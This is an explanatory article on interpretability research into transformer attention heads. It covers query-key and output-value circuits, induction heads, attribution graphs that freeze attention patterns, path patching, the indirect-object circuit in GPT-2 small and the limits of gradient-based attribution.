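# Why Attention Heads Attend Where They Do: Explaining Query-Key Computation in Language Models

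## How an attention head chooses what to read and what to copy

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another. When a model continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", some head has usually retrieved that word from the first sentence. To do this, the head must choose which earlier word in the context to read, then copy something from it. Researchers who study the internals of language models learned to explain the copying first and often treated the choice as given, and the choice is still less well understood.

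### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

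Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and it is the only place where information moves from one position to another. So if a sentence hidden in a web page changes what a model writes three paragraphs later, the effect has to pass through attention.

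Elhage and colleagues pointed out that each attention head in a layer can be treated as adding its own output to the residual stream, which makes it reasonable to study a head alone. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head and adding up the heads' separate outputs gives exactly the same result.

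The individual numbers in a stream vector mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that "feature" has no universally agreed definition, but most people mean some property of the input that a human can interpret. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) mentions a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a feature found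 with SAEs.

A circuit is a set of model components that carry out a task together. Confusingly, each of the two halves of a single head is also called a circuit.

### One head, step by step

An attention head updates the residual stream vector $x_i$ of the token at a query position $i$. To do this, it can read the residual stream vector $x_j$ of the token at any key position $j$ at or before $i$. The head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

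The first two produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, where the stream itself may have thousands. The attention score is their dot product, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$ to keep the numbers in a sensible range:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The score is bilinear in the two stream vectors, meaning it is linear in each when the other is fixed. If $x_i$ is a sum of two parts and $x_j$ a sum of three, the score is therefore exactly the sum of six smaller scores, one for each pair of parts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for explaining attention on this fact.

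Next comes the softmax. The head computes a score for every key position up to $i$, exponentiates each one, and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The results are the attention weights, which together make up the attention pattern. The weights for each query position sum to one. Each weight depends on the scores of all the key positions, whereas a score depends only on its own pair of positions.

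What remains is the copying. Each key position supplies a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head averages the values using the attention weights, maps the average back to full size with $W_O$, and adds it to the stream at the query position:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

For example, suppose three key tokens have scores 4, 2 and 0. Suppose also, unrealistically, that their values are the single numbers 1, −1 and 0, and that $W_O$ leaves these unchanged.

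| Key token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | 54.6 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| second | 2 | 7.4 | 0.12 | −1 | −0.12 |
| third | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The head outputs about 0.75. A score two points higher gives a token more than seven times the weight. The third token would add nothing to the sum whatever its weight, and real heads often attend to such tokens, which are called attention sinks.

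If the scores of the first two tokens are swapped and the values are left alone, the head reads a different token and the output becomes −0.75. The output is also −0.75 if the original scores are kept and the values are swapped instead, but in that case the head reads the same token as before and copies something different from it. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires looking inside the head.

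### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

In the formulas above, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product, and so do $W_V$ and $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head with two matrices instead of four:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from a position once it attends there. Running a model in the form of these two circuits would waste a great deal of computation, but the form simplifies analysis by leaving out queries, keys and values. Queries and keys are intermediate results in computing a score, and values are intermediate results in computing an output.

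Both matrices have as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but their rank, the number of independent directions they use, can't exceed the head size. Most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads of size 64, and so a stream of 768 dimensions. In those models, a single head's QK circuit uses at most 64 directions for queries and 64 for keys. The rest of the stream could change without affecting that head's scores. This leaves room for many heads to pass information to one another through the same stream without interfering.

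The split can also cause a model to make mistakes. Suppose a head in a one-layer transformer with no MLPs has learned two phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the QK circuit gives a high score to the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on the token that attended to it, so the head necessarily raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" too. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type when they multiplied out the matrices of their one-layer models.

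The two circuits have separate parameters, but they read the same stream, so an earlier layer that alters $x_j$ can change both the key and the value. Most models normalise the stream vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves one scaling factor per position that varies with the input. Many current models also adjust queries and keys according to token position, so the score depends on more than the two stream vectors.

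### How heads build on one another

In the first layer, the stream holds little besides token embeddings, so a head's scores depend almost entirely on which tokens are present. In later layers, a head also reads what earlier heads have written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output at the query position changes the later head's query. In K-composition, that output at a key position changes the key there. Both alter where the later head attends. V-composition changes the value, and hence what the later head copies.

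V-composition is the simplest of these, since two copying steps in a row amount to one longer copying step. The two heads act as a "virtual head" whose attention pattern is the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and whose OV matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way, and they let a model choose where to attend using information that no single token contains.

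The standard example is the induction mechanism, which continues a repeated sequence by predicting [B] after [A][B] … [A]. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat". Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the plainest account of how its two heads work together.

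1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat" it reads "cat", and it writes into the stream at "sat" the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "cat". The key at "sat" now carries the note about "cat", and the two match, so the score is high.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "sat" and raises its logit as the next token.

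The algebra is short. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and suppose the previous-token head puts all its weight on position $j-1$. The stream at $j$ then contains $e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$. Ignoring the scale factor and anything earlier heads wrote at the query position, the induction head's score is

$$e_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

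The second term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrix product in the middle gives a large positive number whenever the two are the same, the head will attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates this in terms of features, with the head matching "X" at the query position to "preceded by X" at the key position. A single layer can't do this, because the key at "sat" would be computed from "sat" alone and contain no information about "cat".

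The evidence is strong for the small models. Elhage and colleagues examined the matrix product and found its eigenvalues overwhelmingly positive, as expected of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves. They also fed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues judged the matrices much more complicated to analyse in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. A report of induction heads in a large model may therefore establish what the heads do but not how they do it.

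The two-head story is also a minimum. To measure K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

($\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.) Because of a bug in the code, the original diagram showed only one notable link, from a single previous-token head to the induction heads. The corrected diagram keeps that link but adds others, and two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in a two-layer toy model, then, where the induction heads attend depends on more than a single previous-token head.

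### What attention explains, and what explains attention

Researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. They added that the weights come from trained parts of the model, which an experimenter can't simply detach, and that attention may provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

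That argument runs from the attention weights forward to the output. A separate question, easy to confuse with it, is what produced those weights. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the QK circuit "already legible" because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and then works on making the values readable instead. A plot shows where a head reads, but not which properties of the two positions produced the high score or which earlier components put those properties there. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) were more cautious, writing that even after a large body of work on attention patterns, understanding of the specific features these circuits use was still limited.

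Induction is a mild example of the gap. Someone who saw only the plot would correctly say that a head attended to "sat" and copied it, but would miss that the choice of "sat" depends entirely on the previous-token head, which they would take to be trivial.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes another, stranger case of K-composition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head explains this weight, which looks like noise on a plot. The earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia features into the stream at "a", where the later head's key read them. The later head seems to favour pairs of places that don't belong together, and when Luger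 and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

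## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed

Researchers now often explain a model's output with an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output on a single prompt. The graphs can reveal steps that the text doesn't show. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas before it answers "Austin" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". However, the method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what the heads copied from one position to another but not why they attended there.

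### How an attribution graph is built

MLPs are hard to trace through, because a typical feature is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder is a sparse, more readable substitute for an MLP layer, trained to give the same output from the same input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

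$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of the real MLP. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{y}$ and the amount of feature activity. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

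Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time, on prompts that Ameisen and colleagues had chosen to leave out easy predictions. That isn't close enough to explain a particular output, so they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as constants, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values these had when the original model ran on the prompt. Fixing the attention patterns is called freezing attention.

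The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The input to a feature $t$ is now an exact sum over everything upstream of it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each term is one edge of the graph. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is itself a sum over all the paths from $s$ to $t$. At each layer a path either stays at its position, which changes nothing, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. If $d_s$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes and $e_t$ the direction that feature $t$ reads, a path through one head from position $j$ to position $i$ contributes

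$$a_s \, A_{ij} \; e_t^\top W_{OV}\, d_s$$

The full graph may have millions of edges, so a final pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

### Why the patterns have to be constant

Suppose something makes a small change $\delta$ to the stream at an earlier position $j$. To first order, and leaving normalisation aside, the output of a head at position $i$ changes by

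$$\Delta h_i \approx A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \delta \;+\; A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}\, x_j - h_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}$$

The first term is the change in what the head copies from $j$. The second arises because $\delta$ also changes the key at $j$, and therefore the attention score. If the score rises, the softmax moves weight towards $j$ and away from every other position. The size of that effect depends on the query at $i$ and, through $h_i$, on what the head copies from the other positions, so it can't be written as a fixed weight between two features. Freezing the pattern removes the second term and leaves only the first, which is linear. Normalisation has to be frozen too, because dividing a vector by its own size makes each feature's effect depend on all the others at that position.

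In the three-token example above, an analysis that holds attention fixed credits the first token with 0.87, the second with −0.12 and the third with 0, which gives the output of about 0.75. Suppose that a feature at the query position swaps the first two scores and does nothing else. The values are unchanged, but the credits become 0.12, −0.87 and 0, and the output becomes −0.75. Both sets of credits add up exactly to the output, but neither includes the feature that caused the flip. That feature acts only through the attention weights, which the analysis treats as constants, so it has no edge to the output.

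An experiment with frozen attention patterns won't identify the responsible feature either. If a researcher deletes the feature but holds the attention weights at their swapped values, the output stays at −0.75 and the feature looks irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues hold patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, and they warn that the results leave out any effect on attention.

### Missing reasons and missing heads

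The plainest example from Ameisen and colleagues is a case of induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally". It correctly shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not that the heads picked out that token because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work on two-layer models had already explained this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could be seen as a step backward. Their graph for a multiple-choice question also shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it determined that B was right.

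Holding attention patterns fixed can also make a word look unimportant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their own initial, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by shaping attention patterns, but the graph can't confirm this.

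The graphs also don't show which heads carried an edge. An edge between features several layers apart is a single number, summed over every route through the heads in between, and Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and five layers to cross, there are 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes, since each can pass through any head in a layer or skip the layer, and this doesn't count the different token positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) puts the number of attention components that modulate a single edge in the dozens. Not knowing which head carried an edge makes the first problem worse, because a researcher can't then investigate why that head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues later addressed both problems, using QK attribution to split an attention score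 into contributions from pairs of features, and using head loadings to split an edge among heads.

We also can't safely infer why a head attends to a token from what it copies. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires when the previous token is an adjective. The head attends to that token because of its position, even though what the feature receives depends on the word's meaning.

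### Other methods with the same gap

Direct logit attribution is the simplest way to assign credit to a head. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes it as projecting a component's output onto the unembedding direction of the predicted token. This shows which heads directly raised or lowered that token's logit, and by how much. But because the method starts from the head's finished output, it can't distinguish a head that copied the wrong word because it attended to the wrong place from one that attended to the right place but copied badly.

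Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs give a finer breakdown. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Apart from a constant, the input to an SAE feature splits by head and by the position that each head read from:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\; w_h^\top W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

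where $w_h$ is the part of the feature's reading direction that belongs to head $h$. This split, too, is linear only if the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ are constants. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable. They found hundreds of induction features in the models they studied, such as one that fires on a second "black" when "blackboard" appeared earlier and "board" should come next. For such a feature, the method identifies the head responsible and the earlier "board" that it read. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the things they leave unexplained.

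Still, a head's output can be a good clue to how it attends. One of two induction heads in layer 5 had top features that all involved longer repeats, where at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the SAE by taking real passages with such repeats and replacing one token so that only a single token still matched. That head's average attention to the token induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

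Kissane and colleagues also studied the indirect object task, a standard test case. A sentence introduces "John and Mary", then has John give something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that some heads write a signal about the position of the repeated name, which steers later heads away from that name, but nobody knew what the signal encoded. The SAE features suggested that it records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". When they replaced the signal with one from prompts that had other names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the replacement came from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%. So an SAE on attention outputs can identify the information that redirects a later head, but it doesn't show how that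 head's QK circuit uses it.

Flow methods trace a prediction backwards through the whole network. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are token representations and whose edges are computations, and keeps only the edges that matter most for a given prediction. The method needs one run of the model and no matched pair of prompts, so it works on any text. In Llama 2, Ferrando and Voita found that heads attending to the previous token and heads that merge pieces of words matter in general. The method again calculates a head's contribution as its attention weight times what it copied, without explaining why the head assigned that weight.

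A method can freeze attention and still take the scores into account. Chen and colleagues also hold attention weights at their observed values, but they split the credit that reaches a head equally among its query, key and value sides and pass it back along each. On the indirect object task, they ranked the components that feed the queries of the heads that copy the name. The heads known to suppress the repeated name came first by median rank, which agrees with earlier causal experiments. However, the equal split is a convention, and credit is not the same as causal effect. For example, components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present.

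### The case for freezing

Freezing attention patterns separates what the model does given those patterns from why it has them. The first question has an exact answer. On the prompt studied, every activation and output of the local replacement model matches the original. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, chose this method because it computes exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation factors. They found that when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", features for "accountant" are already active and promote "an" over "a". Those features are at the position where the model makes its prediction, so the step from "accountant" to "an" needs no information from elsewhere, and freezing loses little. The step from "financial records" to "accountant" does need information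 from earlier positions, and freezing leaves unexplained why the model attends to them.

An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) and diverged over further layers. They also froze attention in the original model for this comparison, so the figure excludes error from freezing. They add that with attention frozen, an experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A lowers B more or less by construction, so only the effect on C is a real test.

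Some researchers freeze attention because they want to measure the MLP path. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that store facts from conversations and look them up later. In the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters), they deleted the ten most important features for each operation and compared the damage with that from deleting random features. The difference in the answer's probability was 0.26 for deciding whether to add, update or delete a memory, but about 0.01 or less for extracting facts and for answering from them. These last two operations showed a clear effect only at 4 billion parameters.

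Mao and colleagues define "no detectable signal" as no signal within the MLP path they traced. Their result doesn't show that the smallest model lacks the machinery for using stored facts, since one would expect attention to look up such facts, and the model still answered about a third of the questions correctly.

### How often the graphs help, and who still freezes attention

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't say how many of the failures were due to attention. Transcoder errors are another common cause. When the model refused a garbled request to write malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. But Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which frozen attention alone left the graph "essentially useless". They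 chose case studies in which attention was not central, so the published successes are a poor guide to how often it matters. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that an audit with these graphs would be quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety.

The frozen version is nonetheless the one that spread. A 2025 joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups describes two open-source libraries for making attribution graphs. It reports more than 7,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia, a public research website. At that point nobody had reproduced, on an open model, the extension that accounts for attention. The 2026 studies of planning and of agent memory both freeze attention. So does *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1. It stores the attention probabilities as constants and leaves their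 causes to future work as "a separate, harder problem".

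## Testing queries, keys and values separately by intervention

An analysis that freezes attention can't show why a head attended where it did. To find out, researchers change an input to the head, let the model recompute its attention, and measure the effect on the output. A head reads the residual stream through its query, keys and values, so researchers can change any one of these without changing the other two.

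### Patching an activation and patching a path

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a second prompt that differs in some relevant way, such as having other names. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

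Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the behaviour, and "do" means the experimenter overwrites the activation and lets the rest of the model run. This version, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that is enough to restore the behaviour.

Patching the query at one position can change all the attention scores computed from that query. Patching a key changes only the scores for that key, one for each query position that can attend to it. Patching a value changes none of the head's scores.

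A large effect from patching a query shows that the query matters, but not which earlier component shaped it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this. To test whether one head (the sender) influences another head's query (the receiver), they do the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt. Keep all other heads frozen at their original outputs, recompute the MLPs, and record the query that the receiver would form.
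3. Run the original prompt a last time, replace only the receiver's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The same procedure works for keys and values.

### Splitting a change in a head's output

Write $u_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ for what a head would copy from position $j$, so that its output at a given query position is $h = \sum_j A_j u_j$. In another run the weights are $A'_j = A_j + \Delta A_j$ and the copied vectors are $u'_j = u_j + \Delta u_j$. Multiplying out gives

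$$h' - h = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, u_j}_{\text{pattern}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\, \Delta u_j}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta u_j}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The split between pattern and values is exact. Freezing the pattern and changing the values measures the value part, because the head attends to the same positions but copies different content from them. Freezing the values and changing the pattern measures the pattern part, because the same content is available to copy but the head attends to different positions. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied the first kind of intervention to a whole model and found that freezing all attention scores reduced refusal steering's performance by only 8.83%.

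Neither experiment measures the interaction, which can be large. In the three-token example from earlier, swapping either the first two weights or the first two values changes the output from about 0.75 to −0.75, so the pattern part and the value part are −1.5 each. Swapping both returns the output to 0.75, because the interaction contributes +3. Patching the head's whole output would therefore show no effect, even though the head now attends to a different token and that token's value has changed.

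The interaction is also one reason noising and denoising can disagree. Changing only the pattern in the other run, which has values $u'_j$, gives the pattern part plus the interaction.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. For comparison runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer.

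Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads of seven types. ("S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

| Type | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
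| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last word to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To see what they copy, Wang and colleagues applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at various names and converted the result to logits. The name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover's OV circuit would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the right answer depends on where the head attends.

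That left the keys and the query. When the model processes the first "Mary", it hasn't yet reached the second "John", so the key at "Mary" can't contain information that John is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers is a case of Q-composition.

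They could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with other names, with the positions of the names swapped, or with both. They patched these outputs into the original run and measured the right name's lead in logits:

| Signal about the word | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
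|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The lead is roughly $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. With both signals inverted, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" did originally. The position signal seems to be relative, since patching from sentences with longer openings left the lead at 3.57. This fits what Kissane and colleagues later found, that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

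The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from somewhere else. Path patching into their values traced this information to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in these heads lowered the lead by at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads here supply a pointer to an earlier position instead of predicting the next word, so a head's usual label may not describe its role in a particular task.

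The study explains the name movers' attention in terms of other heads' attention, which is partly unexplained. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. Several heads affected those patterns through the keys, but none had a significant effect through the queries. The study also leaves the MLPs unexplained. The model still did well when any single MLP other than the first was removed, but it couldn't do the task when all the later ones were removed together.

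If the model rules out John because his name is repeated, as the account says, then repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the other person instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account doesn't explain. The circuit is an average over 15 sentence templates, so the heads that matter on a single prompt may differ.

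### Multiple choice in a larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, chooses the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Attribution graphs with frozen attention don't explain this step. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. The queries of these heads depend on earlier heads that attend to the *text* of the right answer, most of all on one head in layer 24.

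Lieberum and colleagues then tested the QK circuit alone. They patched in attention patterns computed from another question's queries and keys and left the values unchanged. The patch worked just as well after they had compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions. They guessed that these dimensions encode something like "Nth item in a list", but this was only partly right. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the model did badly. The values at the labels seemed intact, but the heads barely attended to those positions, which suggests that the QK circuit failed. They call this last observation anecdotal.

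### Why gradients miss queries and keys

Patching takes a separate run for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

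This assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate however far the activation moves. The assumption holds for values, at least up to the head's own output, which is linear in them. But queries and keys act through the softmax, which flattens out when one weight is close to 1.

Suppose a head reads two keys with scores 10 and 0. The weight on the first is

$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995$$

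Now a patch lowers the first score by 20, to −10. The weight falls to about 0.00005, so the head reads the other token instead. But the slope of the weight at the starting point is only $A(1-A) \approx 0.000045$, which multiplied by −20 predicts a change of −0.0009. This estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100, so the gradient almost entirely misses a decisive choice of token, which a researcher would want to find.

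Kramár and colleagues found that many of the worst underestimates were indeed for queries and keys. They worry more about underestimates than overestimates because researchers normally check only the top-ranked components by real patching. Researchers will therefore notice if a component ranks too high, but they may never check one that ranks too low.

Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, it combines the noise query with the clean keys to get the patched attention weights, and then estimates

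$$\hat{I}^{Q} = \big(A^{\text{patch}} - A^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

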